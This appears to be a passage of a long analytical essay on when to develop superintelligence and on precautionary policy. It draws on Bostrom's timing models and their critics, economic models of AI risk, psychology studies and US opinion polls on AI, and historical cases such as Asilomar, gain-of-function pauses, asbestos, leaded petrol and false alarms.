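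People alive today also differ over when to launch superintelligence. The old and the sick have less time to wait, and people with miserable lives have less to lose. Bostrom therefore argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favors an earlier launch. It would instead favor a later one if life beyond about seventy added little, because the young would then be risking most of what they value for a small gain. He rejects that premise, arguing that old age is unattractive now because of illness and loneliness, which he expects superintelligence to remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

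### Objections and replies

In the online discussion published with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that a count of healthy years omits other things existing people want, such as happy lives for their children and the survival of the world. He also expected people to quote the surgery comparison as a general argument for speed. Bostrom found that plausible, but replied that he didn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics and was working out what one part of a more complex view would imply. He added that concern for children favours delay, while concern for ageing parents favours haste. This answers Kulveit's point about living relatives but not his point about the wish that humanity continue, which Bostrom left for a separate analysis of extinction risk.

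The commenter habryka was much harsher, comparing the person-affecting view to that of someone who would kill others to avoid dying. He thought that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on preventing climate change or managing nuclear waste, so their conduct is closer to the person-affecting view than to equal concern for everyone who might ever live. But habryka answered that caring less about future people is different from being indifferent to extinction. Almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if all those now alive lived happily to the end. I think habryka is right, which means that neither view describes what most people value.

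Another reader tested how much a mixed view would change the results by rerunning the basic timing model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk falling 10% a year, the delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. Expected life fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the chance of extinction at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. Even this modest concern for future generations was enough to overturn the advice to hurry, since no combination in the basic table still led to an immediate launch and every date moved back by at least four years. The reader called the method crude. The 10% is also an average, and a young person gives up very little by waiting while an eighty-year-old may give up everything.

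The go/no-go model scores failure as zero, but some outcomes might be worse than death. The commenter cousin_it feared that a few powerful people would control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years of misery, each as bad as a good year is good, launching would be worthwhile only if (1 − x) × 1,400 − x × 1,400 exceeded 40. The limit on x would be about 49% rather than 97%, and worse or longer misery would lower it further.

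The other main complaint was that medicine might extend life without superintelligence. One critic noted that the paper includes scenarios in which death rates drop before the launch but never estimates how likely they are. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing the dead for later revival, would justify a slower pace, but he observed that longevity medicine has advanced slowly and that hardly anyone signs up to be frozen. He wrote that if people could somehow become safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favour much slower and more cautious development. His conclusion therefore depends partly on a forecast about medicine, and evidence about ageing research could change it.

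### Growth against extinction

The results of Bostrom's models depend mostly on the prospect of longer life. The economist Charles Jones asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how much risk is worth taking for faster economic growth. As Bostrom summarises it, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer is extremely sensitive to how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

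To illustrate the reasoning, suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Running it a little longer is worthwhile if the extra consumption is worth more than the risk to everything people already have. That is true as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption (the growth rate divided by the risk). Suppose a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today. That ratio rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

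How fast the ratio rises depends on γ, which also mattered for learning. If γ is 1, the ratio reaches ten after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is 33%. If γ is 2, it reaches ten after about four and a half years, when consumption has grown by 57% and the accumulated chance of extinction is only 4.4%. Economists commonly use both values, so reasonable people who agree entirely about AI could still disagree about whether to accept a 33% or a 4.4% risk of extinction.

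The tolerable risk becomes much larger if AI also reduces mortality. Rich people may have little use for more goods, but they can still want more years of life, the same thing they would lose in an extinction. This explains why Bostrom can allow for some risk aversion and still conclude that delays should be short. The claim that most needs evidence is therefore that AI would greatly extend life rather than merely make people richer.

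Growth can reduce background risk too. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) that humanity may be passing through a dangerous period in which it can build weapons of mass destruction but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. If so, faster growth could improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it raised the danger for a while. A planner would then have to compare the risk from AI with the background risk of a dangerous period that AI might shorten.

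### Adopting a technology gradually

Bostrom treats deployment as a single event, though he acknowledges that it may happen in many steps. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model industries adopting a new technology one after another while society learns whether it will cause a disaster. If society learns that it will, some of the industries already using it can't switch back. In their model, the best policy is to begin slowly and speed up as time passes without a disaster and confidence grows.

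In the model, if the possible damage from a technology grows in proportion to its productivity, faster improvement justifies slower adoption, contrary to the usual view that a more promising technology should be adopted sooner. A technology that is improving quickly will be more valuable later, so waiting to learn about the damage sacrifices less relative to what is at stake. Without regulation, companies adopt the technology too soon because they keep the profits and bear only part of the damage. A uniform rule for every industry helps but usually can't correct this completely, because the possible damage differs between industries such as advertising and the power grid.

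Gradual adoption works when people can learn from early use and survive its failures. If a hospital system misreads scans in one region, regulators everywhere else can learn from the errors. But if the first serious failure could kill everyone, years without a disaster would be weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because nobody would survive to observe a disaster. Regulators would then need evidence from tests before deployment, and the decision would again resemble Bostrom's single launch.

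## Experiments and surveys on how people judge new technology

Models of delay require assumptions about people's values, such as how much they care about future generations and how much risk they will accept. Psychologists and pollsters can learn something about these values by asking people. They have also studied why people object to new technologies, and those reasons affect how much weight regulators should give the objections.

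### Measuring aversion to playing God

*Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science* (Waytz and Young, 2019) reports a series of studies on the playing-God objection with Americans recruited online. Waytz and Young defined playing God as taking the role of "some higher, metaphysical power" to intervene in nature or human affairs.

In the first study, 164 people considered 19 scientific procedures, such as human cloning and genetic tests for desirable traits in unborn babies. Half rated how far each procedure amounted to playing God, and the other half rated how morally acceptable it was, so nobody could adjust one answer to fit the other. Procedures that the first group rated higher for playing God were generally less acceptable to the second group. The correlation was fairly strong, at −0.50, but with only 19 procedures the true correlation could plausibly be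 anywhere from about −0.06 to −0.78.

In the second study, 365 people answered both questions about four practices. The correlation was −0.45 for genetically modified organisms, −0.43 for childhood vaccination, −0.25 for drones that fire missiles autonomously and −0.17 for technologies that contribute to climate change. The result for vaccination counts against treating the reaction as a guide to danger.

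Waytz and Young then developed a scale to measure how averse a person is to playing God in general. People rate from 1 to 6 how much they agree with each of seven statements. One is "playing God is morally wrong", and another is that life-and-death decisions are better left to God. Some of the others don't mention God.

People with higher scores were less generous to science. When 304 people decided on funding for government agencies, higher scorers gave less to the National Science Foundation (a correlation of −0.30) and somewhat more to the Defense Department and federal prisons, so they didn't want less funding for everything. Two other studies used real money, though only 30 cents per person. Among 275 people who could keep the money or donate it, higher scorers gave slightly less to stem-cell research, but the statistical significance of this result depends on 11 people who made unusually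 large donations.

In the other donation study, 306 people had to divide the money between two charities fighting vitamin A deficiency. One of them promoted golden rice, which scientists have genetically modified to supply the vitamin. Waytz and Young told everyone that golden rice was the better solution and that Nobel laureates endorsed it, yet people who scored higher on aversion to playing God still tended to favour the other charity. The correlation was only −0.13, so this aversion explained less than 2% of the differences in how people divided the money. The correlation was also no longer statistically significant once Waytz and Young allowed for politics and religion, although they argue that neither explains the result.

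### New procedures and familiar ones

Novelty seems to account for part of the reaction. Waytz and Young told 494 people about two procedures for manipulating processes in human cells. One was established and had known risks, while the other was new and reduced those risks. On a scale of 1 to 7, people rated the new procedure slightly higher for playing God (3.36 against 3.09) and slightly lower for moral acceptability (5.08 against 5.26), although on average they found both acceptable.

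This fits Kirkham's view that the complaint isn't mainly about risk. But a sensible person might suspect that a new procedure has undiscovered dangers, however it is described.

A follow-up study with 903 people compared science with law. Half read about the same two procedures, and the other half read about an established and a new way of sentencing drug offenders.

| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Established practice | New practice |
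|---|---|---|
| Science: playing God | 3.51 | 3.77 |
| Science: morally acceptable | 5.21 | 4.98 |
| Law: playing God | 2.66 | 2.64 |
| Law: morally acceptable | 4.70 | 4.96 |

People preferred the older practice in science and the newer one in law. Waytz and Young conclude that the reaction isn't a general dislike of change and is stronger where people think something other than humans is in charge. That is plausible, but worry about hidden dangers could also explain the result. A procedure that alters human cells might do permanent damage, whereas a legislature can repeal a bad sentencing rule. Many participants may also have thought existing drug sentences were bad, which would make any alternative attractive.

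In the final study, Waytz and Young asked people to write about a time when they had played God, when someone they knew had done so, or when they had made a meal. Everyone then rated the 19 procedures from the first study. Average acceptability was about 4.05 in the two playing-God groups and 3.82 in the meal group. Waytz and Young suggest that recalling an example made playing God seem less novel or risky. But people wrote about killing garden insects, giving birth and running a small business, so the exercise may have just reminded them how many harmless things the phrase can cover. Waytz and Young excluded people who couldn't think of an example, which left 217 and 208 in the playing-God groups and 318 in the meal group. They found that this imbalance didn't explain the result.

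The participants were all Americans taking surveys for small payments, and the effects were mostly small. Many of the results are correlations, so the cause could run the other way. Waytz and Young acknowledge that people who already dislike modified food may call it playing God to justify their dislike.

No independent team appears to have repeated these studies, and a related finding about AI has not held up. Earlier researchers had reported that thinking about God makes people more willing to rely on AI. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated five online experiments from that work, but not three others, and found almost no effect. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, lists correlations no higher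 than 0.03. This result doesn't directly test Waytz and Young's, but it is a reason to be cautious about small effects in online samples.

### Status quo bias and the reversal test

If people object to a procedure partly because it is new, one might dismiss the objection as status quo bias, which Bostrom and Ord (2006) define in *The Reversal Test* as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the customers with reliable service and 58% of those with unreliable service chose to keep what they had, while fewer than 6% of either group chose what the other group had. It is unlikely that so many people in both groups already had the service that suited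 them best.

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a way to detect status quo bias. Suppose someone thinks that safely raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall. We then ask whether lowering it would be good. If they say no, as almost everyone will, they must believe that human intelligence is at a local optimum, where a small change in either direction would make things worse. Few of the possible levels can be local optima, so it would be a coincidence if ours were one. The person therefore needs to explain why it is, and if no explanation is available, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

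People sometimes have good reasons to prefer the status quo. The ratio of heart size to body size is probably close to the best available, because evolution would have eliminated worse ones. The United States might reasonably keep its old units of measurement because switching to metric would cost too much. A change may also be too risky, or may benefit only people who don't yet exist and to whom we owe nothing. Bostrom and Ord reject all four reasons in the case of intelligence.

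Bostrom and Ord add a second version of the test to account for the disadvantages of switching. In this version, a poison in the water supply will slightly damage everyone's brain, so people take a safe gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to make up for it. Years later the poison disappears. Everyone will now become cleverer unless somebody poisons the water again, which would be absurd. They conclude that the higher level of intelligence is better, and that the therapy would have been worth using even without the poison.

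Critics have argued that the reversal test applies to fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that its burden of proof can be met in ways they overlooked. Someone might hold, for example, that valuable things deserve some loyalty because they already exist, so it isn't always right to replace them with something slightly better. The test also needs a quantity that people can raise or lower, so it is hard to apply to cloning a person, which is a single step with no obvious opposite. Bostrom and Ord themselves say the test gives a less definite answer when the proposed change is very large.

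The explanation from risk matters most for a precautionary principle. Bostrom and Ord reply that an uncertain change may turn out better or worse than expected, so uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. But this reply assumes the expected-value rule, which Buchak gives reasons to modify. If the government in the payoff example holds back because the harm from ruin would far exceed the benefit from success, its reason doesn't depend on which option is the status quo.

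The test works better against a dislike of change itself. If the safer of Waytz and Young's two procedures had been the established one, hardly anyone would have wanted to switch to the more dangerous one. People who prefer the more dangerous one need another reason, such as its longer record, and trials of the new procedure could eventually remove that reason. Even so, a biased objection can be correct, since a technology that people distrust because it is new may still be unsafe.

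### Whether people think AI crosses a line

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 2,519 American adults, conducted in October 2025. It included questions about AI that come close to the playing-God objection. The funders included the John Templeton Foundation, which supports research on science and religion.

| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
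|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI in science and technology will cross boundaries that should never be crossed | 59.4% | 21.7% | 18.9% |
| It will allow us to control nature in ways that humans shouldn't | 39.7% | 28.1% | 32.0% |
| Humanity should not have the power to create AI | 28.9% | 24.9% | 46.2% |
| Creating AI is wrong regardless of the potential benefits | 26.5% | 24.0% | 49.5% |
| Given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.8% |

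Most people expect AI to cross a boundary, but only about a quarter reject it regardless of the benefits, and 61% of the same sample supported AI research. So when people talk about boundaries, they usually mean something weaker than a prohibition. The quarter who reject AI outright are still a large group, and if they mean what they say, no evidence of safety would satisfy them.

Surveys have trouble separating principled objections to a technology from worries about its consequences. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, measures principled opposition to autonomous weapons by agreement with three statements, one of which is that using such weapons is morally unacceptable. But a person might agree because she expects the weapons to kill more civilians. To find out, a pollster would have to ask whether she would still object if they killed fewer. The study acknowledges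 that its questions don't vary the consequences this way. Consequences do seem to matter to many people. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) cites research in which perceived benefits influenced acceptance of AI more strongly than perceived risks.

### How worried people are

The longest series of comparable figures comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation that recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses. In June 2025 it asked 5,023 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Pew's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) reports that 50% were more concerned than excited, 10% were more excited than concerned, and 38% felt both equally. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that a year later the figures were 52%, 9% and 37%.

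In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, a Pew survey report, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) found that 57% of adults rated AI's risks to society as high, while 25% rated its benefits as high. The question was about using AI, not about developing more powerful systems, and people's worries were mostly not about catastrophe. When Pew asked those who saw high risks for their main reason, 27% mentioned the loss of human abilities and connections, and 17% mentioned losing control of AI. So only about one adult in ten both rated the risks as high and gave loss of control as the main reason.

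Pew also asked about the opportunity cost of avoiding AI. Only 21% were extremely or very concerned that people would miss chances to improve their lives by being too reluctant to use AI, while 51% were that concerned about people becoming less able to do things for themselves. This fits Sunstein's view that people overlook what they lose by going without a technology. But the answers don't prove that people overlook this loss, because they may have considered both dangers and correctly judged one to be larger.

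People also judge AI differently depending on its use. In the 2025 survey, 66% wanted AI to have at least a small role in developing medicines, but 73% wanted it to have no role in advising people about their faith in God. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI doing healthcare tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, though Americans were generally open to it handling medical tasks if a human reviewed its work. These people seem to want safeguards that fit the use, which is closer to the European Commission's idea of proportionality than to a ban.

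### Polls on slowing AI

Several organisations have polled Americans on the pace of AI development. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 voters, commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates tighter regulation. News organisations have sponsored later polls. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) describes one by Axios and Harris, and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* covers the network's own survey of 1,001 registered voters. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports the most recent, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

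| Poll | Choice described in the report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | Slow AI development down, or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Get AI right even if progress is slower, or advance quickly despite mistakes | 77% get it right, 23% advance quickly |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
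| AP-NORC, 2026 | AI is developing too fast, at about the right pace, or too slowly | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |

The Axios Harris wording makes caution hard to reject because few people want mistakes. The Fox question gives a reason for each side but no middle option. AP-NORC offered a middle option, and nearly two-thirds still said "too fast". The majority for slowing down therefore holds across sponsors and wordings, though its size varies with them.

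The 64% think the present pace is wrong and would change it in a particular direction, so it is hard to accuse them of failing the reversal test. The test is harder for the 27% who think the pace is about right, because they have to explain why both a faster and a slower pace would be worse.

None of these questions specifies how much slower development should be or what people would give up for it. A person who wants AI to slow down might mean a delay of a few months or of ten years, and versions of Bostrom's model favoured each. The polls also don't establish what people would want if other countries refused to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in September 2026. People generally wanted to slow AI, but very few wanted to stop it completely, and most thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. The United States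 could do both only if China also slowed down or if the United States were far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead.

Support for an outright barrier is harder to measure. Another poll that the AI Policy Institute commissioned from YouGov in 2023 surveyed 1,118 Americans, and 63% of voters said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. This goes further than precaution, because the reported wording has no condition such as "until developers show that it is safe". Some of the 63% might accept superintelligence on that condition, and some who disagreed with prevention might support a temporary ban. The poll is also three years old, and its sponsor has a position on the question.

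Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, took the 2023 poll on slowing down as a sign that ordinary people are more likely to "adopt or prefer a precautionary principle" than elites are. The poll supports him if he means a cautious attitude. It doesn't show that people want any particular rule, since preferring slower progress doesn't settle who should bear the burden of proof or what evidence would be enough.

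### What public opinion can establish

Surveys of opinion can supply only part of a cost-benefit calculation. They can help to estimate the losses from a false alarm and from a missed warning, because those losses depend partly on what people value. But the probability of harm depends on the technology, so an AI system would be no less likely to escape control if everyone in the country believed it was safe.

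Trends in opinion are a reason not to treat worry as a measure of risk. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was still 52% in 2026, although AI systems had become far more capable. While the overall share held steady, concern fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans and rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats. Both parties were living with the same technology, so something other than its dangers must have caused at least part of these changes.

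Public opinion has a stronger claim to influence who decides and how much risk they may impose. A company that takes a serious risk with other people's lives needs justification beyond its own confidence, and it can't claim their consent if most of them want it to slow down. Surveys could also improve on Buchak's assumption that other people are very cautious. Pollsters would have to ask directly how much risk people would accept, for example whether they would accept a stated chance of catastrophe in exchange for a cure for a common disease. Future people can't be surveyed, so Buchak's assumption would still apply to them.

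People can support caution without agreeing on who should enforce it. In the Fox News poll, 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% preferred state governments and 24% preferred Congress. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the federal government to keep AI under human control. The two results are compatible, but a legislature would learn different things from them, because the Fox question asked people to choose one overseer and the AP-NORC question asked how much a goal mattered.

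In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) value surveys as a way to give people affected by AI a voice in its development and governance. They warn that results depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing, and report that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain. These national differences matter for a technology whose failure could affect everyone. An American majority can give American regulators a mandate to slow development, but it can't accept the risks or give up the benefits on behalf of people in India.

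## What happened when earlier technologies were restricted or let through

History can help show how often early warnings about a technology turn out to be right, which polls can't do. Scientists and governments have restricted some technologies and let others through, and in many cases people now know how great the danger was.

### Recombinant DNA

In the summer of 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, lectured in Sicily on joining DNA from a virus that infects bacteria to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the debate in Europe and the United States, quotes him recalling that about eighty people stayed up until midnight discussing the hazards. Berg had planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that an escaped strain might spread cancer, and he put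 off the experiment. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, people were especially worried because most of those doing such work were biochemists, who had less experience than microbiologists in handling dangerous organisms.

Other scientists worried more about the precautions. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that Francis Black of Yale warned a 1973 meeting on the dangers of virus research that safety measures would reduce the number of grants and delay the control of cancer. He thought it right to accept some risk, even if five or ten people died, because the research might save many more.

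In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until an international conference could assess the risks. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. Nobody had shown that either was dangerous. The letter had no legal force, but scientists seem to have complied.

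About 150 people, mostly scientists but also some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar, on the California coast, in February 1975. They agreed almost unanimously that work could resume under containment, meaning barriers to keep the organisms in. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended planning containment into every experiment and matching it as closely as possible to the estimated risk.

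| Estimated risk | What the experiment might produce | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Nothing that scientists expect to be harmful | Ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory |
| Low | A new type of organism, with no sign that it is more dangerous | Limited access, and safety cabinets for work that makes a lot of spray |
| Moderate | An organism that could well cause disease or ecological damage | Safety cabinets, lower air pressure indoors, and bacteria that survive poorly outside |
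| High | An organism that could cause severe harm | Airlocks, showers and filtered air, with rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

They advised against a few experiments altogether for the time being, including any with DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the researchers it funded. In 1977 specialists in gut infections concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was too weak to cause an epidemic. NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the DNA was far less infectious inside bacteria than as an ordinary virus. NIH began relaxing its rules within three years of issuing them and by the early 1980s had exempted most laboratory work.

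People still disagree about the lesson of Asilomar. *Trust in Science*, an article about the later debate on editing human embryos, notes that many regard it as a success story. James Watson signed the 1974 letter but later regretted it and thought the danger imaginary. The absence of a disaster can't settle the matter, as with Jonas's prophecies of doom. Experience since the rules were relaxed is better evidence. Scientists have done an enormous number of these experiments with light precautions and no known epidemic, so the danger from most of them was probably very small from the start.

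Nobody could have known this in 1974, and a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger turns out not to exist. The full moratorium lasted only about seven months. If an epidemic would have done 1,000 times as much harm as the pause and the containment, then by the break-even formula used earlier for false alarms and missed warnings, they were worthwhile if the chance of an epidemic was above about 0.1%. Black's objection still matters, because the harm from the pause includes any medical treatments it delayed. But the restrictions ended when the evidence changed, which limited that harm.

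A less flattering explanation is that the scientists wanted to keep control of their own field. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg recalling a fear that public debate would bring "crippling restrictions on molecular biology". The organisers also left out deliberate misuse and largely set aside whether people should engineer other people. Governments dealt with weapons separately through the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). Asilomar is therefore evidence about how to handle accidents in a field where a few hundred specialists do the work and can test their fears with few resources.

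### The pause on gain-of-function research

A later American pause, on gain-of-function research, had a less clear outcome. This research gives a microbe new or stronger abilities, usually to learn how it might become more dangerous in nature. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made a deadly bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Flu researchers then voluntarily stopped such work for about a year. In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals.

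The US government lifted its pause on funding gain-of-function research in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of each risky proposal. The White House issued a broader policy in 2024. In May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy.

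These pauses in virus research didn't settle the argument the way the work after Asilomar did. Researchers could show that a weakened gut bacterium was harmless without creating anything dangerous, but to find out whether a flu virus can become a pandemic virus, they may have to make one. Supporters say the knowledge could improve vaccines and surveillance, while critics say other methods would provide most of it. Officials also have trouble defining the work they want to stop, since much ordinary virology changes what a virus can do.

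### Two missed warnings

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, collects cases in which people ignored signs of danger. One is asbestos, a fireproof mineral whose dust damages the lungs. In 1898 a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported harm to the workers who breathed it. In 1906 a French inspector described about fifty deaths at an asbestos textile factory. By 1930 a British government study had found that lung disease was common among asbestos workers. Britain introduced dust controls the next year but seldom enforced them. Evidence linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955 and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, around 1960. Britain did not ban all asbestos until 1999.

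The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. The agency cites a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, when the link with mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have spared about 34,000 victims and saved roughly 19 billion euros. Mesothelioma usually takes decades to appear, so by the time deaths confirmed the link, most of the later victims had already been exposed.

The history of asbestos is weaker evidence for a precautionary principle than it first seems. By 1930 at the latest, everyone responsible knew that the dust disabled and killed workers, which was enough to justify strict controls without a precautionary principle. Precaution would have made a difference before then, and in 1965, when the cancer risk to people outside the factories was still uncertain.

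Lead in petrol, which the European Environment Agency covers in a second volume, is a better test. American companies began adding a lead compound to petrol in 1923 to make engines run smoothly. In 1924 several refinery workers who made the compound went mad and died. Nobody doubted that it was poisonous in concentrated form, but it was uncertain how traces of lead in exhaust fumes would affect the public. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925 while a government committee examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers. The committee found no good reason for a ban, and sales resumed. But the committee warned that the danger might look different once leaded petrol was widely used, and asked the government to keep studying the question.

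Sales of leaded petrol were paused in 1925, as some recombinant DNA research was in 1974, but only long enough for a small study. Afterwards nobody independent was responsible for finding out whether the approval had been a mistake, and the industry paid for most of the research for the next forty years. Rich countries began removing lead from petrol in the 1970s, as evidence grew that small amounts harm children's brains, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

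### Why case histories mislead

More stories like these are easy to collect, but they can't show how often caution is worthwhile, because some outcomes leave far better records than others.

| | The technology is harmful | The technology is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| People restrict it | They avert a disaster, and nothing happens for anyone to record | They lose benefits that few people ever see |
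| People let it through | Victims, lawsuits and inquiries leave a long record | Users benefit, and people forget that anyone was worried |

Ignoring a correct warning reliably leaves victims who can be counted, but restricting a harmless technology may not. *Late lessons* started from 14 well-known hazards, so it covered only warnings already known to be correct. Suppose experts give 1,000 early warnings, 50 of them correct, and governments ignore all 1,000. A historian who studies the 50 disasters will find a clear warning before each one and may conclude that governments should always listen. But governments that heeded every warning would also have restricted 950 harmless things.

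The agency's first volume also notes that the costs of precautions are usually definite and fall on particular companies, while the harm from doing nothing is vaguer and more widely spread. This is a further reason for the political delays that Sunstein described. But benefits that people never received are also vague and widely spread. For example, when a company abandons a drug, the patients who would have taken it do not know who they are.

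Averted disasters become visible when one country takes a precaution and another doesn't. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. Elsewhere pregnant women took it, and about 10,000 children were born with severe defects, while the United States had only a small number of cases. Without the evidence from other countries, Kelsey's caution would have looked like a needless delay. According to PreventionWeb's summary of the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, five of its stories illustrate the benefits of responding quickly to early warnings. Five selected stories can't show how often precaution helps, so several researchers have tried to count cases instead.

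### Counting false alarms

The editors of the first *Late lessons* asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none that they thought suitable. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups. They compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation.

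A case had to pass two tests to count as a real false alarm. A government must have acted to reduce the suspected risk, and later science must have shown with "high confidence", meaning a probability of at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner relied mainly on reviews by international and national scientific bodies. Four cases passed:

- **Swine flu.** In 1976 the United States set out to vaccinate everyone against an epidemic that never came.
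- **Saccharin.** From 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on this sweetener.
- **Food irradiation.** American regulators were slow to allow the use of radiation to kill germs in food.
- **Corn blight.** In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it wrongly expected a crop disease to return.

Hansen and Tickner judged that the risk was real in about a third of the 88 cases, and that the science was still unsettled in another third. In most of the rest, no government had acted, the critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or the dispute was about a precaution that carried its own risks. They conclude that "fear of false positives is misplaced".

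The counting rules favour that conclusion, because an unsettled case doesn't count as a false alarm even if the danger looks unlikely. Mobile phones count as unsettled, although most reviews had found no harm from up to ten years of use. If one counts only the four false alarms and the roughly 30 real risks, false alarms make up about one in eight cases instead of fewer than one in twenty. Neither fraction is an error rate for precaution, since nobody knows how many precautionary measures governments took in all, and the 88 are only the ones that someone objected to in writing.

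Hansen and Tickner also ask whether a risk existed, which is a different question from whether the response was worth its cost. They classify acid rain as a real risk, although critics had said it did little or no damage to American forests, because a federal assessment found damage to some sensitive forests, especially spruce and fir at high altitude. The same assessment found that most forests were not known to be affected. A regulator could accept all of this and still think a particular pollution limit too strict or too lax.

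Some alarms caused harm even though no government acted on them. A small study published in 1998 suggested a link between autism and the vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella. Hansen and Tickner exclude the case because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, but vaccination rates in Britain still fell.

Only two of the four confirmed cases bear directly on technology development. Regulators kept irradiated food off the market and put a warning on saccharin. In the other two, the government took extra measures instead of restricting a product, and one of these, the swine flu campaign, was a large medical intervention. It began after twelve soldiers in New Jersey fell ill, one fatally, with a flu resembling the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918–19. President Ford committed $135 million to producing vaccine for the whole population. About 40 million Americans received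 it, and some died or became seriously ill as a result.

One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. That would have kept the choice open, the approach recommended in models of option value, but waiting to learn more is useful only if there is still time to act. The head of the federal disease control agency thought distribution would take too long. He had some reason to think so, because a flu epidemic in 1957 had arrived early, when people had received no more than about a quarter of the doses.

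The dispute over nitrites, which preserve bacon and other cured meat, had a better outcome. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites can form chemicals that cause cancer. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal kind of food poisoning, so a ban might have killed people too. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C, or a similar compound, that blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after intensive monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of detectable amounts of the chemicals. Plausibly, the ban would fail Steel's consistency test and the milder rule would pass it. Regulators could find the milder rule because chemists understood how both dangers arose.

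### Europe and the United States compared

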